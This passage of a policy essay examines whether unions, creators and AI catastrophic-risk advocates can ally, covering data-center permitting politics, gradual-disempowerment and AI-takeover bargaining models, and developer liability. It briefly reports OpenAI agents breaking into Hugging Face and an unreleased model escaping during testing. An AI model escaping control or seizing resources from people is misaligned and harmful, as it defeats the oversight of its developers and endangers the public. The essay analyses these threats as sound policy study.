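Many workers also have a financial interest in AI beyond their jobs. Mills Rodrigo points out that AI companies' valuations are holding up the stock market, and that much of union members' financial future depends on that market. Leicht thinks a pause would probably cause a crash in AI investment. Such a crash would hurt a retired plumber's pension fund as well as the shareholders of OpenAI's suppliers.

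Creators who want payment face a milder version of the same conflict. The Authors Guild proposes annual payments for books already in AI models, and these would end when the models went out of use. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't affect that income, since existing models could stay on sale. But an author who depended on the payments would have a reason to oppose anything that took those models off the market, and possibly anything that bankrupted their makers.

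### Sanders's moratorium

Two federal bills in 2026 made unions choose between more data centers and fewer. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to halt data center construction nationwide while policymakers assessed the effects of AI. According to Wilkins, he wanted to pause AI development until there was a safety net for the workers it displaced. On those terms, Congress could end the pause by helping displaced workers generously, even if nobody had learned to control superintelligence.

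In April 2026, Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Shawn Fain of the auto workers and Randi Weingarten of the teachers' federation joined Sanders at a press conference in Washington. Shuler called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous." Axios reported that Sanders was gathering labor leaders to press Congress for the moratorium, but none of the three endorsed it in the remarks Axios quoted. Mills Rodrigo notes that Weingarten had also appeared at the event where Sanders unveiled his bill, yet she said over the summer that her union did not support a national moratorium.

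The building trades fought moratoriums in Washington and in the states. So while some labor leaders gave strong speeches supporting Sanders, others lobbied hard against him, and his bill did not become law.

### The permitting law

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) has become law, and it will make data centers easier to power and build. Its text is mostly about energy. The law speeds up federal permits for solar farms, power lines and pipelines, narrows environmental reviews, and makes it harder for a later administration to revoke a permit. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) still calls it "very much a data center bill," because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to getting new AI infrastructure running.

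Several of the bill's provisions make projects harder to stop in court. As the bill stood in October, opponents would have had 150 days to sue over an environmental review, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *S.5653 Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) Coalition Letter* (2026), which free-market groups wrote to support the bill. If a court found a flaw in the review, it could send the review back to the agency without canceling the approval, so construction could continue while officials corrected the review.

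The act also offers something to people who live near data centers. A new program gives local governments technical advice, and other provisions are meant to make developers pay for their own power. The AI Now Institute is a research group that studies the power of technology companies. Its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) called these ratepayer protections "token" and the whole bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. It also objected that the bill would override some of the few powers that states, towns and tribes have over technology companies.

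Unions took both sides:

| Union | Position on the act | Main reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Boilermakers | For | Deadlines for federal reviews, fewer lawsuits, more power plants to build |
| Laborers | For | Union jobs at prevailing wages, and approvals that politicians can't easily withdraw |
| Longshore and warehouse workers | Against | Weaker environmental review, less public say, data centers on public land |
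| Flight attendants | Against | Large companies could override communities, weeks after voters had shown their distrust of AI companies |

The act's supporters had concerns well beyond AI. The Laborers' union, LIUNA (2026), blamed an outdated and ambiguous permitting process for delaying or canceling projects and depriving its members of tens of thousands of job opportunities. Its statement did not mention data centers, and the union had been endorsing permitting bills for more than a decade. The International Brotherhood of Boilermakers' *Permitting Reform Vote Is TODAY* (2026), which gave members a script for calling Congress, promised work on gas and nuclear plants, refineries and carbon capture. These unions would probably have supported the act even if AI chatbots did not exist.

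The act is therefore poor evidence of construction workers' views on AI, but it better shows what an alliance could ask them to give up. Catastrophic-risk advocates who want less computing power for frontier AI would have needed these unions to turn down pipelines and power stations as well as data centers, after the unions had waited ten years for the chance to build them faster.

The opponents weren't acting out of fear of superintelligence either. In its letter to the House, the longshore union, ILWU (2026), worried about rivers, public land and the cost of energy. It regretted that the bill lacked an amendment, offered by three Democratic senators, that would have banned data centers from national forests and Interior Department land. The flight attendants' president, Sara Nelson, came closer to the politics of AI when she wrote that the bill's biggest supporters included "the AI lobby,"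 in a letter reproduced in full in Johnson (2026), *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA*. But neither union asked Congress to halt data center construction everywhere. Both said they favored better permitting rules but opposed this version. Nelson wanted national standards for jobs and the environment, plus local negotiations in which workers and communities would "share in the benefits."

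Johnson, a climate writer who opposed the act, also lists the nurses' union, the National Education Association and several public-employee unions among its opponents. He says the act threatens the jobs of tens of thousands of federal employees, which would give public employees their own material reason to oppose it. His list, which may be incomplete, doesn't include Weingarten's federation, the smaller of the two national teachers' unions.

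### How it passed

Two senators from each party negotiated the act. LegiScan's *US Congress SB5653* (2026) dates its introduction to September 30, 2026. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, about two weeks after midterm elections in which voters rejected data centers in dozens of places. The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, and President Trump signed it two days later. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) records the signing under the number of the House bill that became the final act.

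Democrats were about to take control of the House, and any version of the bill seemed less likely to pass after that, so opponents needed to delay it by only a few weeks. Nelson asked for such a delay when she urged representatives to start again in the next Congress. Protesters went to Hakeem Jeffries's office in Brooklyn the day before the House vote.

Most House Democrats voted no, but 46 voted yes, and the act would have failed if 37 of them had switched. It isn't known how many of the 46 were responding to the building trades. Some may have wanted more wind and solar power, which depends on new transmission lines. Still, a request from the construction unions probably makes it easier for a Democrat to justify voting with Trump and the oil industry. After the vote, the International Brotherhood of Boilermakers celebrated "greater job opportunities for skilled trades workers" in *Boilermakers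 Union applauds passage of Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026).

The Boilermakers had also told their members that the AFL-CIO supported the bill. If so, the federation was backing a law in December that would probably speed up the AI race its president, Shuler, had attacked in April. The two positions may be consistent, since Shuler had complained of a race without "guardrails or protections for people" and may see a permitting law that brings union jobs as a protection. Still, the federation's reported support suggests that catastrophic-risk advocates shouldn't count on it when a measure to slow AI conflicts with construction work. The flight attendants' union belongs to the AFL-CIO but opposed the bill, so advocates may find it more useful to approach affiliated unions one at a time.

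### Suspicion of extinction talk

Many people with no stake in data centers still don't want to campaign alongside catastrophic-risk advocates, because they think the warnings serve AI companies. Brian Merchant, a journalist who has collected accounts from illustrators and translators who lost work to AI, made this argument in a March 2023 Los Angeles Times column, "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be." In his view, executives say their own product frightens them because it makes good advertising. He reasoned that a program that might end the world must be extremely powerful, and that a business that hears this will worry about being left without it.

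Critics add that frightening predictions take attention from people whom AI is already hurting. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, argued in The Atlantic in November 2023 that policymakers should concentrate on the problems AI is causing today. An illustrator who has lost half her commissions can easily see why, because she needs a court or legislature to deal with her case soon, while the executives who trained a model on her pictures are discussing the fate of humanity on television.

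Some of the companies' behavior fits the charge of advertising. Their chief executives signed the extinction statement, which committed them to nothing, but OpenAI and Google then opposed SB 1047, which would have imposed duties on them. Merchant could fairly say that a company would act this way if it wanted a reputation for dangerous power without the regulation.

But this argument explains the executives' warnings much better than everybody else's. Hinton and Bengio aren't selling a chatbot, and a company gains little from a campaign to prohibit its main project. A warning can also be true even if the motive behind it is self-interested, just as missiles are deadly even when their manufacturer boasts about it. The argument gives creators a good reason to distrust a vague statement signed by chief executives, but a much weaker reason to reject a bill that those executives are trying to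 defeat. Adam Conover, the comedian who made a video for SB 1047, drew roughly this distinction.

The writers' groups missing from the Pro-Human AI Declaration haven't said why, so it is hard to know how many creators' organizations have stayed away because of such doubts.

### Does extinction talk lower concern about present harms?

The claim about attention is easier to test, at least for the general public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants across the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterward.

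Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about its immediate effects on society, and others about its benefits. Participants then reported how much various risks from AI worried them. If catastrophe stories crowd out other concerns, people who had just read them should have been less worried than the rest about harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

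Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which worried them much more in all conditions. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about harms to workers such as illustrators. The sample was large, and the researchers tested for the effect three times.

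The experiments can't settle whether the same is true of legislators or the press. A survey respondent can say she is very worried about everything, but a Senate committee with one free morning has to choose between a hearing on engineered pathogens and one on cloned voices. A newspaper has one front page and perhaps two reporters who understand AI. Extinction talk could push present harms off both agendas without changing any voter's opinion. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also very different from following three years of news coverage, and Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said, which may not match what they would campaign or vote for.

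The record in American legislatures gives the critics only limited support. Chuck Schumer devoted one of his nine Senate forums to doomsday scenarios, a session he could have spent on another subject, but he also held forums on the workforce and on copyright. In California, Newsom signed the bills on digital replicas and vetoed the one on catastrophic risks. Congress has passed a law against sexual deepfakes but none requiring safety tests of frontier models. Senator Mark Kelly used the risk of extinction to introduce a bill about jobs, so in that case talk of extinction may have drawn more attention to a present harm.

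None of this shows what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might have passed a copyright law by now, or paid less attention to AI overall. A researcher could count hearings, bills and news stories on each subject before and after the May 2023 statement, but it would be hard to separate the statement's effect from that of ChatGPT, which had come out six months earlier and made every kind of AI story more common.

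## Whether job loss is an early stage of losing human control

One view is that job loss and loss of human control are the same problem, although the dispute over attention treats them as two competing for the same hearings. If governments and companies look after people largely because they need people's work, then AI that replaces workers also takes away much of their power, without any AI having to rebel. A union defending jobs would then be helping to prevent a catastrophe, even if its members never thought about superintelligence.

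The claim that job loss is an early stage of losing human control is very convenient for anyone building an alliance between unions and AI safety advocates, so it deserves some suspicion. The argument explains why workers' bargaining power matters beyond the workplace, but it is much less successful at showing that unions and catastrophic-risk advocates need the same laws.

### Gradual disempowerment

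Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their institutions step by step, even if AI improves slowly and no AI system tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They do it partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
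3. AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes that dependence, and deliberate steering gets harder too.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to the others. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to influence both laws and public opinion.
6. People end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and may eventually struggle to feed themselves.

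Most of the argument depends on the second step. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders and have families among the people they might have to suppress. A company needs its staff, so a strike hurts it. AI could weaken all of these constraints within the same few decades.

The part about culture covers creators. Until now, ideas have needed living people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to die out. If AI systems produce and pass on most culture, that limit disappears, and human artists may end up in niche markets or directing AI systems.

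Kulveit and colleagues think people might grow richer while having less and less say. In a worse case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either way, the loss of influence could be permanent, because people would no longer have the leverage from strikes, taxes and protests that they'd need to reverse it. A country that held back on AI might also fall behind its rivals. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

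It also includes a simplified economic model in which wages rise and then collapse before AI can do every task. If the model is right, workers could be getting raises shortly before they lose their leverage, and a union that waited for mass layoffs before acting would be too late.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) make a narrower, economic argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, comparing AI to oil. Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for countries whose governments get most of their revenue from resources such as oil or minerals rather than from taxing their citizens' work. Many of these governments neglect their people, since better schools don't increase oil revenue. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to behave the same way.

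They think AI would be worse than oil, because oil runs out, which gives a government some reason to prepare its people for other work, and workers still have to extract it. They suggest watching where states get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent from oil.

The two accounts aren't fully independent. Drago and Laine thank David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, for his help, so their agreement counts for a little less than it seems to. (They also thank Anton Leicht, who opposes a broad AI safety movement.)

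### How much leverage people need

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) formalizes the intuition about leverage as a model of bargaining between humans and an AI population with its own goals. If AI remains only a tool, humans bargain with whoever controls it.

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so people need only a quarter of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. Suppose also that a quarter is enough to sustain human workers and their institutions, and that the AI doesn't care about people. If the AI shares, it keeps three-quarters of all resources and uses them at full productivity with human help, so it gets 75 percent of its maximum output. Sharing is better for it if it could get only 60 percent without human help, but keeping everything is better if it could get 80 percent.

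People can lose their leverage well before AI replaces the last worker. In this example, they lose it when the AI can produce 75 percent of its maximum output alone. Once the AI needs no help, people can keep their quarter only if they can threaten to destroy more than a quarter of its output, and a given amount of damage matters less as output grows.

Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable. The model also treats humanity as a single negotiator, which no union can be. But it does show that the most important quantity is how badly production suffers without people, which union negotiators already think about a lot.

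### Will anyone still need human workers?

The simplest objection is that there will always be work for people. Mohseni discusses the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that many people may still have well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, because the supply of AI will be limited. Smith allows for one exception, which is that if energy can be turned into more computing power, it might be profitable to take that energy away from people. New kinds of work may also keep appearing, in which case AI might always depend on people.

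Drago and Laine reply with the example of teachers. They argue that parents will probably still want a human to teach their children, but nobody powerful will have a reason to fund schools if educated workers no longer bring in revenue. This reply is inadequate because parents could vote for schools or pay for them with income from shares. The example works only if votes and ownership have also stopped protecting people, and both claims need separate arguments.

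### Votes without strikes

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It also suggests concentrating redistribution on those who lose their jobs. Retired people are a fairly good example of how people can keep political influence without jobs. They have no employer to strike against, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. But retired people live in countries that still depend on workers, and nobody has tried running a democracy in which hardly anyone works.

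*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) replies much more pessimistically that it is "simply delusional" to expect democracies to restrain AI companies, because they already tolerate huge inequalities of wealth and influence. That goes too far, since several American states have passed laws binding those companies. But the argument gets some support from the autumn of 2026, when voters turned against data centers in local ballots and President Trump signed the permitting law anyway a month later.

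People could also lose control of their opinions while keeping their votes. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a formal model in which AI makes persuasion cheaper, so elites who need a majority find it worthwhile to shape what voters want, and they tend to push society toward division. Competition between elites can reverse this. So it matters whether AI companies and their political opponents remain rivals, as they were in the midterms.

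*Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* suggests that ordinary people gained unusual power after industrialization because factories brought workers together, which helped them organize and strike, and because states needed taxes and soldiers. It also says that there is no single accepted theory of what caused democracy. If democracy also depends on habits and beliefs, it might long outlast the need for human labor.

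### Norway and Oman

Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and it is one of the richest and most democratic countries. Drago and Laine answer that Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and that few countries can copy it. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states that were already quite democratic did not.

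Norway's example should be more reassuring than Drago and Laine allow, at least for the United States and Britain, which would also be democracies before the windfall arrived. But Norway isn't a very good test of their theory, because by their own figure oil provides only about 30 percent of the state's revenue, and the government still needs Norwegians to work. It shows that a democracy can manage a lot of unearned money, but not what happens when a state no longer needs its people's work.

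Oman is more informative. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year, and autocrats ruled both for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, found that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. (One 2026 paper on AI taxes lists Oman among the countries where most citizens live in "abject poverty," which is hard to square with these figures.)

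Omanis therefore got clinics but not control of their government. Drago and Laine doubt that even the clinics would be safe once AI is advanced, because a ruler can withdraw concessions after the danger has passed, and surveillance and cheap drones could make a revolt hopeless.

*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a formal model of capitalism, supports part of this. In the model, elites redistribute just enough to prevent a revolution, but a promise made under threat is credible after the threat fades only if institutions, such as the right to vote, make it hard to break. The paper cites evidence that between 1820 and 1938, European states tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution rose. The practical lesson for a union is to get rights into law while employers and governments still need its members.

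### Who would own the AI?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes replying to Kulveit and colleagues, objects that wages aren't people's only source of income. Humans own the AI systems and data centers, so they would still receive the income these produce. If AI systems earned money themselves, governments could tax it. The likely result would be extreme concentration of power among a few owners and officials, who would have strong reasons to keep control for themselves. The notes offer a guess that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either that concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

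Kulveit and colleagues do mention one possible answer, that owning capital may not preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But they lost it to other people. Showing that every owner would lose power requires explaining why AI systems would come to own property or spend their owners' money badly, and both explanations depend heavily on misaligned AI.

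A world run by a few dozen owners would be bad enough for most workers. Wide ownership might prevent it, but probably won't come about by itself. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), which models several schemes up to full automation, predicts that a narrow group will capture most of the gains if governments do nothing. Even Norway's sovereign wealth fund, at a 3 percent return, would pay each citizen only about $9,000 a year. But unlike a welfare payment, ownership could also give people a vote on what companies do.

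### What labor's share of income shows

Workers' share of national income is falling, as would be expected if AI has begun to make them less necessary. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that American employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, while corporate profits took a record share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* shows that the official labor share, a different measure, also reached its lowest level since the series began in 1947.

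Most of that fall happened before ChatGPT existed. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the labor share at 63.9 percent in early 2000. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it had already dropped to around 54 to 57 percent in the 2010s. That drop accounts for about 7 to 10 of the 11 points lost since 2000. In a speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001.

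AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but these figures can't separate its effect from that of other changes. They also don't fit well with Kulveit and colleagues' claim that labor's share of the American economy had stayed close to 60 percent for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues used a different data series, but in the official one, labor's share had begun to fall more than 20 years before they published.

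A fall in workers' share of income doesn't show that employers need people less, either. Crosby notes that unemployment was relatively low, and a company that needs every employee may still pay them a smaller part of what it earns. It would be more useful to measure what Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make.

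### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out unions, protest and social conflict, as if people would watch passively. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters struck partly over AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize.

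This criticism is fair, and the alliance is an example of what those stories omit. But resistance doesn't always work. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and expects workers whose livelihoods depend on AI's growth to become its loyal defenders. America's building trades already fit that description fairly well.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats the problem as less urgent because the process is slow, so people could study it as it unfolds and respond later, with AI's help. That is reasonable as long as they still have the means to respond, but if Mohseni's model is roughly right, they could lose their leverage at a threshold that nobody notices crossing.

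### Where the link breaks

Even if every step of the argument were true, workers and catastrophic-risk advocates could still disagree about redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution may just move the problem. A government that supports everyone with taxes on AI has leverage over its citizens, who no longer have much over it. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund would draw on taxes of this kind. The fund would be far too small to turn the United States into a rentier state, but a much larger version would move the country in that direction.

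Many workers might accept such a settlement. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and most said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. The median worker would leave for 70 percent of their salary among those who mainly valued pay, and for 80 percent among those who valued the job for its own sake. Kelly's bill would set unemployment benefits at about that level, but only for half a year.

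A fifth of workers said they would stay even if offered 120 percent, so money wouldn't satisfy everyone. The offers were also hypothetical, and Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. Still, the results suggest that a generous government could buy off much of the anger about automation. Workers who took the money might not notice that they had also given up a source of political power.

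Bernie Sanders's plan for public stakes in AI companies includes voting shares, which would preserve more human control than dividends would. His proposed moratorium fits the argument about control poorly because it could end once displaced workers had a safety net.

Job loss is also not an early stage of losing control if people lose control suddenly, as a developer could inside its own offices. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without high unemployment, and protecting call center jobs wouldn't have stopped them.

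Safety research that makes AI obey its developer more reliably reduces the risk of a rogue system, but it could also make the developer's owners more powerful by giving them a workforce that never strikes or refuses an order. An alliance would find this problem harder to discuss. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't sufficient. Mohseni considers the workers' side and concludes that human usefulness can't substitute for alignment.

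The remedies also apply to different people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes worker displacement in its pathway to a gradual loss of control, and concludes that managing that risk depends in large part on how society integrates AI and meets people's needs. Frontier safety rules mostly bind developers at a much earlier point.

Some union goals overlap with proposals from Kulveit and colleagues. The researchers propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and the AFL-CIO already wants human review before an automated system can discipline or fire anyone. The researchers also suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidize human participation in important work, which a union could support. But they expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries would profit from getting around them.

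### Who uses the argument

Catastrophic-risk advocates have used the theory most. In September 2025, Luke Drago explained it in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). A month later, the institute listed much the same fear first among the concerns in its call to prohibit superintelligence. The phrase "race to replace" in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which two national unions endorsed, is a very short version of the idea.

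Researchers have also used it to argue for a tax. *Position* (2026) proposes that governments adopt a "token tax" on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense, but the tax would itself make governments more dependent on AI revenue, so it would have to give citizens some control over the money.

Union leaders and politicians seem more comfortable using parts of the argument. Randi Weingarten and Mark Kelly have both warned of catastrophe and backed help for displaced workers, but they seem to have presented job loss and catastrophe as two emergencies, without claiming that one leads to the other. Liz Shuler came closer to connecting them at the Senate's first AI forum in 2023, where she asked for workers to have a say in AI development while companies still had some reason to give them one.

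## Developer liability as common ground

People who disagree about which harms from AI matter most could still agree that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause. A law on developer liability needn't mention extinction, layoffs or cloned voices, but it must specify who may sue, what they must prove and what they can win. Safety advocates, unions and creative workers have reasons to want different rules on these points.

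### Negligence, strict liability and the right to sue

Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. This is hard to prove for a frontier model because the developer holds most of the evidence and experts don't agree on what reasonable care requires.

Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to unusual activities that stay dangerous even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and he thinks developing frontier AI is similar. Product liability law can also make a careful manufacturer pay for a defect, but the customer still has to show that the product was defective.

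A private right to sue lets injured people go to court themselves. Without one, they depend on a public official who may have other priorities.

Catastrophic-risk advocates mainly hope that liability will deter disasters, so they care much more about how much a developer has to pay than about who gets the money. Unions have more reason to care about compensation for members who get hurt. Actors want a claim over their own voices and faces that they could use to refuse a deal or to get paid for one, even if nothing has gone wrong.

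Developer liability wouldn't help a call center worker whose employer replaces her with a chatbot that works well. The law doesn't treat losing work to a better product as an injury, so she would have no claim even under strict liability.

### SB 1047's liability clause

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), relied on negligence and gave almost nobody a private right to sue. Under the bill, only the state's attorney general could have sued a developer for money.

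The attorney general would have had to prove that the developer broke one of the bill's rules. The most important rules required reasonable care to prevent "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A court would have considered how good the developer's safety plan was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with rivals' plans, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. A developer that did all this well could have caused a disaster without being liable under the bill.

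If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged or stole property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have been fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For later violations, the limit rose to 30 percent. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power would therefore have risked a fine of $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have asked for damages, punitive damages and a court order. Because an imminent threat was enough, he could have acted before any harm occurred.

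The bill would have put the fines into a state enforcement fund. Victims could still have sued under existing law, and developers could not have used contracts to shift their liability onto customers. Employees would have gained one small right of their own, to ask a court to stop a developer from retaliating against them for whistleblowing.

According to the California State Assembly, the sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Unions later supported the bill even though none of their members could have sued for damages under it. That fits SAG-AFTRA's explanation that it wanted to prevent mass harm, and it suggests that unions will sometimes support a deterrent without gaining financially from it.

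### Three federal bills

Three bills in Congress would give injured people more power to sue than SB 1047 did.

| | AI LEAD Act | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general | Individuals and companies | The person imitated, or whoever holds the rights |
| Whom | Mainly developers | AI companies | Anyone who knowingly spreads a replica, makers of cloning tools, and online platforms |
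| For what | Harm from a careless design, a missing warning, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Using personal data or copyrighted work without consent | Unauthorized digital replicas |
| How much | Actual losses, with no fixed sum | Up to three times the loss, plus punitive damages | $5,000 to $750,000 per work |
| Known backers | Encode, trial lawyers, child-safety groups | Few on record | SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO |

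The *AI LEAD Act* comes closest to a general liability law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The bill treats an AI system as a product and its "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of its design, so a developer couldn't avoid liability by saying it hadn't intended them (U.S. Senate, 2025). Someone suing over a defective design would usually have to show that a reasonable, safer design existed. But if a model was dangerously defective when the developer sold or distributed it, the developer would be strictly liable, even if it had taken "all possible care."

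The bill would also change who pays when a business uses somebody else's model. If the developer was in court and could afford to pay, the judge would normally have to drop the business from the case, unless the business had altered or deliberately misused the model. (Altered copies of open-weight models raise further problems.)

The bill's strict liability covers products that a developer has sold or distributed, so it doesn't seem to cover an unreleased model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. This is a serious gap for catastrophic-risk advocates such as Leicht, who worry most about models that are still inside a company.

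The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists 12 endorsers. They include Encode, the trial lawyers' association, several parents' groups and Bria, an AI company, but no union or creators' guild. Durbin had previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents described how chatbots had harmed their children. Encode's support shows that a group working on frontier safety rules can join a campaign about present harms, though here its partners were parents and lawyers.

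Hawley's other bill, which he introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in July 2025, covers training data. It would let individuals and companies sue, according to TheWrap's *New Congressional Bill Bans AI Companies From Training on Copyrighted Works*. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes in *Senate Bill Would Ban Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) that winners could get triple damages, punitive damages and their lawyers' fees. Companies couldn't force these claims into private arbitration, according to AGORA's machine-written summary, *S2367 AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act 2025*.

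Under the bill, if a court decided that training on a book without permission had cost its author $1,000, the developer would owe her $3,000. A developer that had used a million such books could owe $3 billion before any punitive damages. The bill would give the Authors Guild much of what it wants. It isn't clear which unions, creators' groups or safety groups have endorsed it.

The actors' bill has the clearest union support. More than 16,000 people had signed SAG-AFTRA's open letter for it by mid-June 2026, according to Fuster's (2026) *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*. The bill cleared a Senate committee that month. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Senate panel backs bill that could cost platforms $750k per AI deepfake*, an individual who broke the law would owe $5,000 per work, a company would owe $25,000, and an online service that didn't comply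 could owe up to $750,000.

Most developers of frontier AI would not be liable under the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). The bill makes the maker of an AI tool liable only if the tool is designed or marketed mainly to imitate particular people without permission, or has little other commercial use. A company whose general-purpose model can imitate thousands of voices wouldn't be liable for how its users used those voices. This may help explain why OpenAI supported an earlier version of the bill.

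The NO FAKES Act would also let SAG-AFTRA keep bargaining over digital replicas. The act normally limits a living person's license to 10 years and requires the contract to describe the intended uses, but these rules wouldn't apply where a union contract already covers replicas.

### Weil's case for using tort law

Weil has argued in detail for using tort law, the law on compensation for injuries, to reduce catastrophic risk. A company that trains a dangerous model keeps the profits while everybody shares the risk. If it had to pay for the harm it could expect to cause, it would have a reason to look for precautions that no regulator had thought of, which is an advantage when nobody is sure which precautions work.

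American law doesn't currently do this well. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law review article, Weil gives two reasons: victims have to prove negligence, and courts greatly limit punitive damages. His proposal, outlined in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), combines strict liability with compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages.

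Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should play a smaller part, mostly filling gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, the risk that developers impose on other people. The three scholars seem right about the worst cases, because no court could award damages after human extinction, and even a much smaller disaster could bankrupt the company that caused it.

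### The disaster that nobody can pay for

Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $2 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $2 billion a year. If the developer could pay at most $200 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected cost is only $200 million a year, so it has a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster.

Now suppose that better security would cut the risk in half and cost $400 million a year. The public should want the developer to buy it, because it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. The developer would save only $100 million, so it would be $300 million worse off each year. Strict liability wouldn't change this, because the problem is how much the company can pay. Its executives may care about more than money, but liability is supposed to work even if they don't.

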